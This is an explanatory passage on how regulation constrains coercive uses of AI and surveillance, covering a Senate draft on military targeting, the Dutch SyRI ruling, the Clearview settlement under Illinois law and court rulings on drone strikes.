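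Rules can also produce the evidence that opponents need. Journalists and campaigners discovered the searches for immigrants and protesters in Flock's network because officers had to record a reason for every search. The records that the Senate draft requires could provide similar evidence about targeting. American forces hit 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. At half an hour per target, reading the records for all of them would take 6,500 hours, or about a year's work for four people. But the records would probably be secret, and the Pentagon has been slow to publish even its investigation of Minab. The records would help most if Congress or an independent inspector had a right to read them.

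A rule is more likely to restrain a use if it includes a test that the system can fail. Amsterdam abandoned its welfare software after it performed worse than the existing method in a trial. A rule that requires only a review or a signature lets almost any system through once officials have done the paperwork. The Senate draft contains both kinds of rule. Its requirements for realistic tests and for a way to shut a weapon down can keep a bad system out of service if the testers have enough staff and independence. Its requirement for "appropriate" judgement probably cannot, because nobody has decided what would be inappropriate.

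### Laws that have stopped a use

Most laws that have ended or prevented a coercive use of AI concern domestic surveillance. Besides the city bans and the Israeli ruling on virus tracking, there are two notable cases.

A Dutch government system called SyRI combined records on work, housing, benefits and debts to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. The authorities used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the government would not explain how it worked and nobody could check it. The government stopped using it and did not appeal. In 2024, however, parliament passed a law, which critics call "Super SyRI", that lets public bodies pool data in other ways.

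A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get people's consent before collecting face scans. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under this law. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies across the United States, and to stop selling to police in Illinois for five years. Police elsewhere could still buy access. Legislators wrote the law before Clearview existed and had fingerprint payments in shops in mind, so a broadly written right can cover technology that lawmakers did not foresee.

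In both cases, the people affected could go to court in the country where the system operated, and they relied on a law that gave them individual rights. Directive 3000.09 gives no one such rights, and the people most likely to die in an American strike are foreigners. American courts have repeatedly refused to hear cases about drone killings. In July 2025 Germany's constitutional court rejected a complaint from two Yemenis whose relatives had died in an American drone strike. They wanted Germany to do more to prevent unlawful strikes that rely on the American air base at Ramstein. The judges accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad, but found that the conditions for that duty had not been met.
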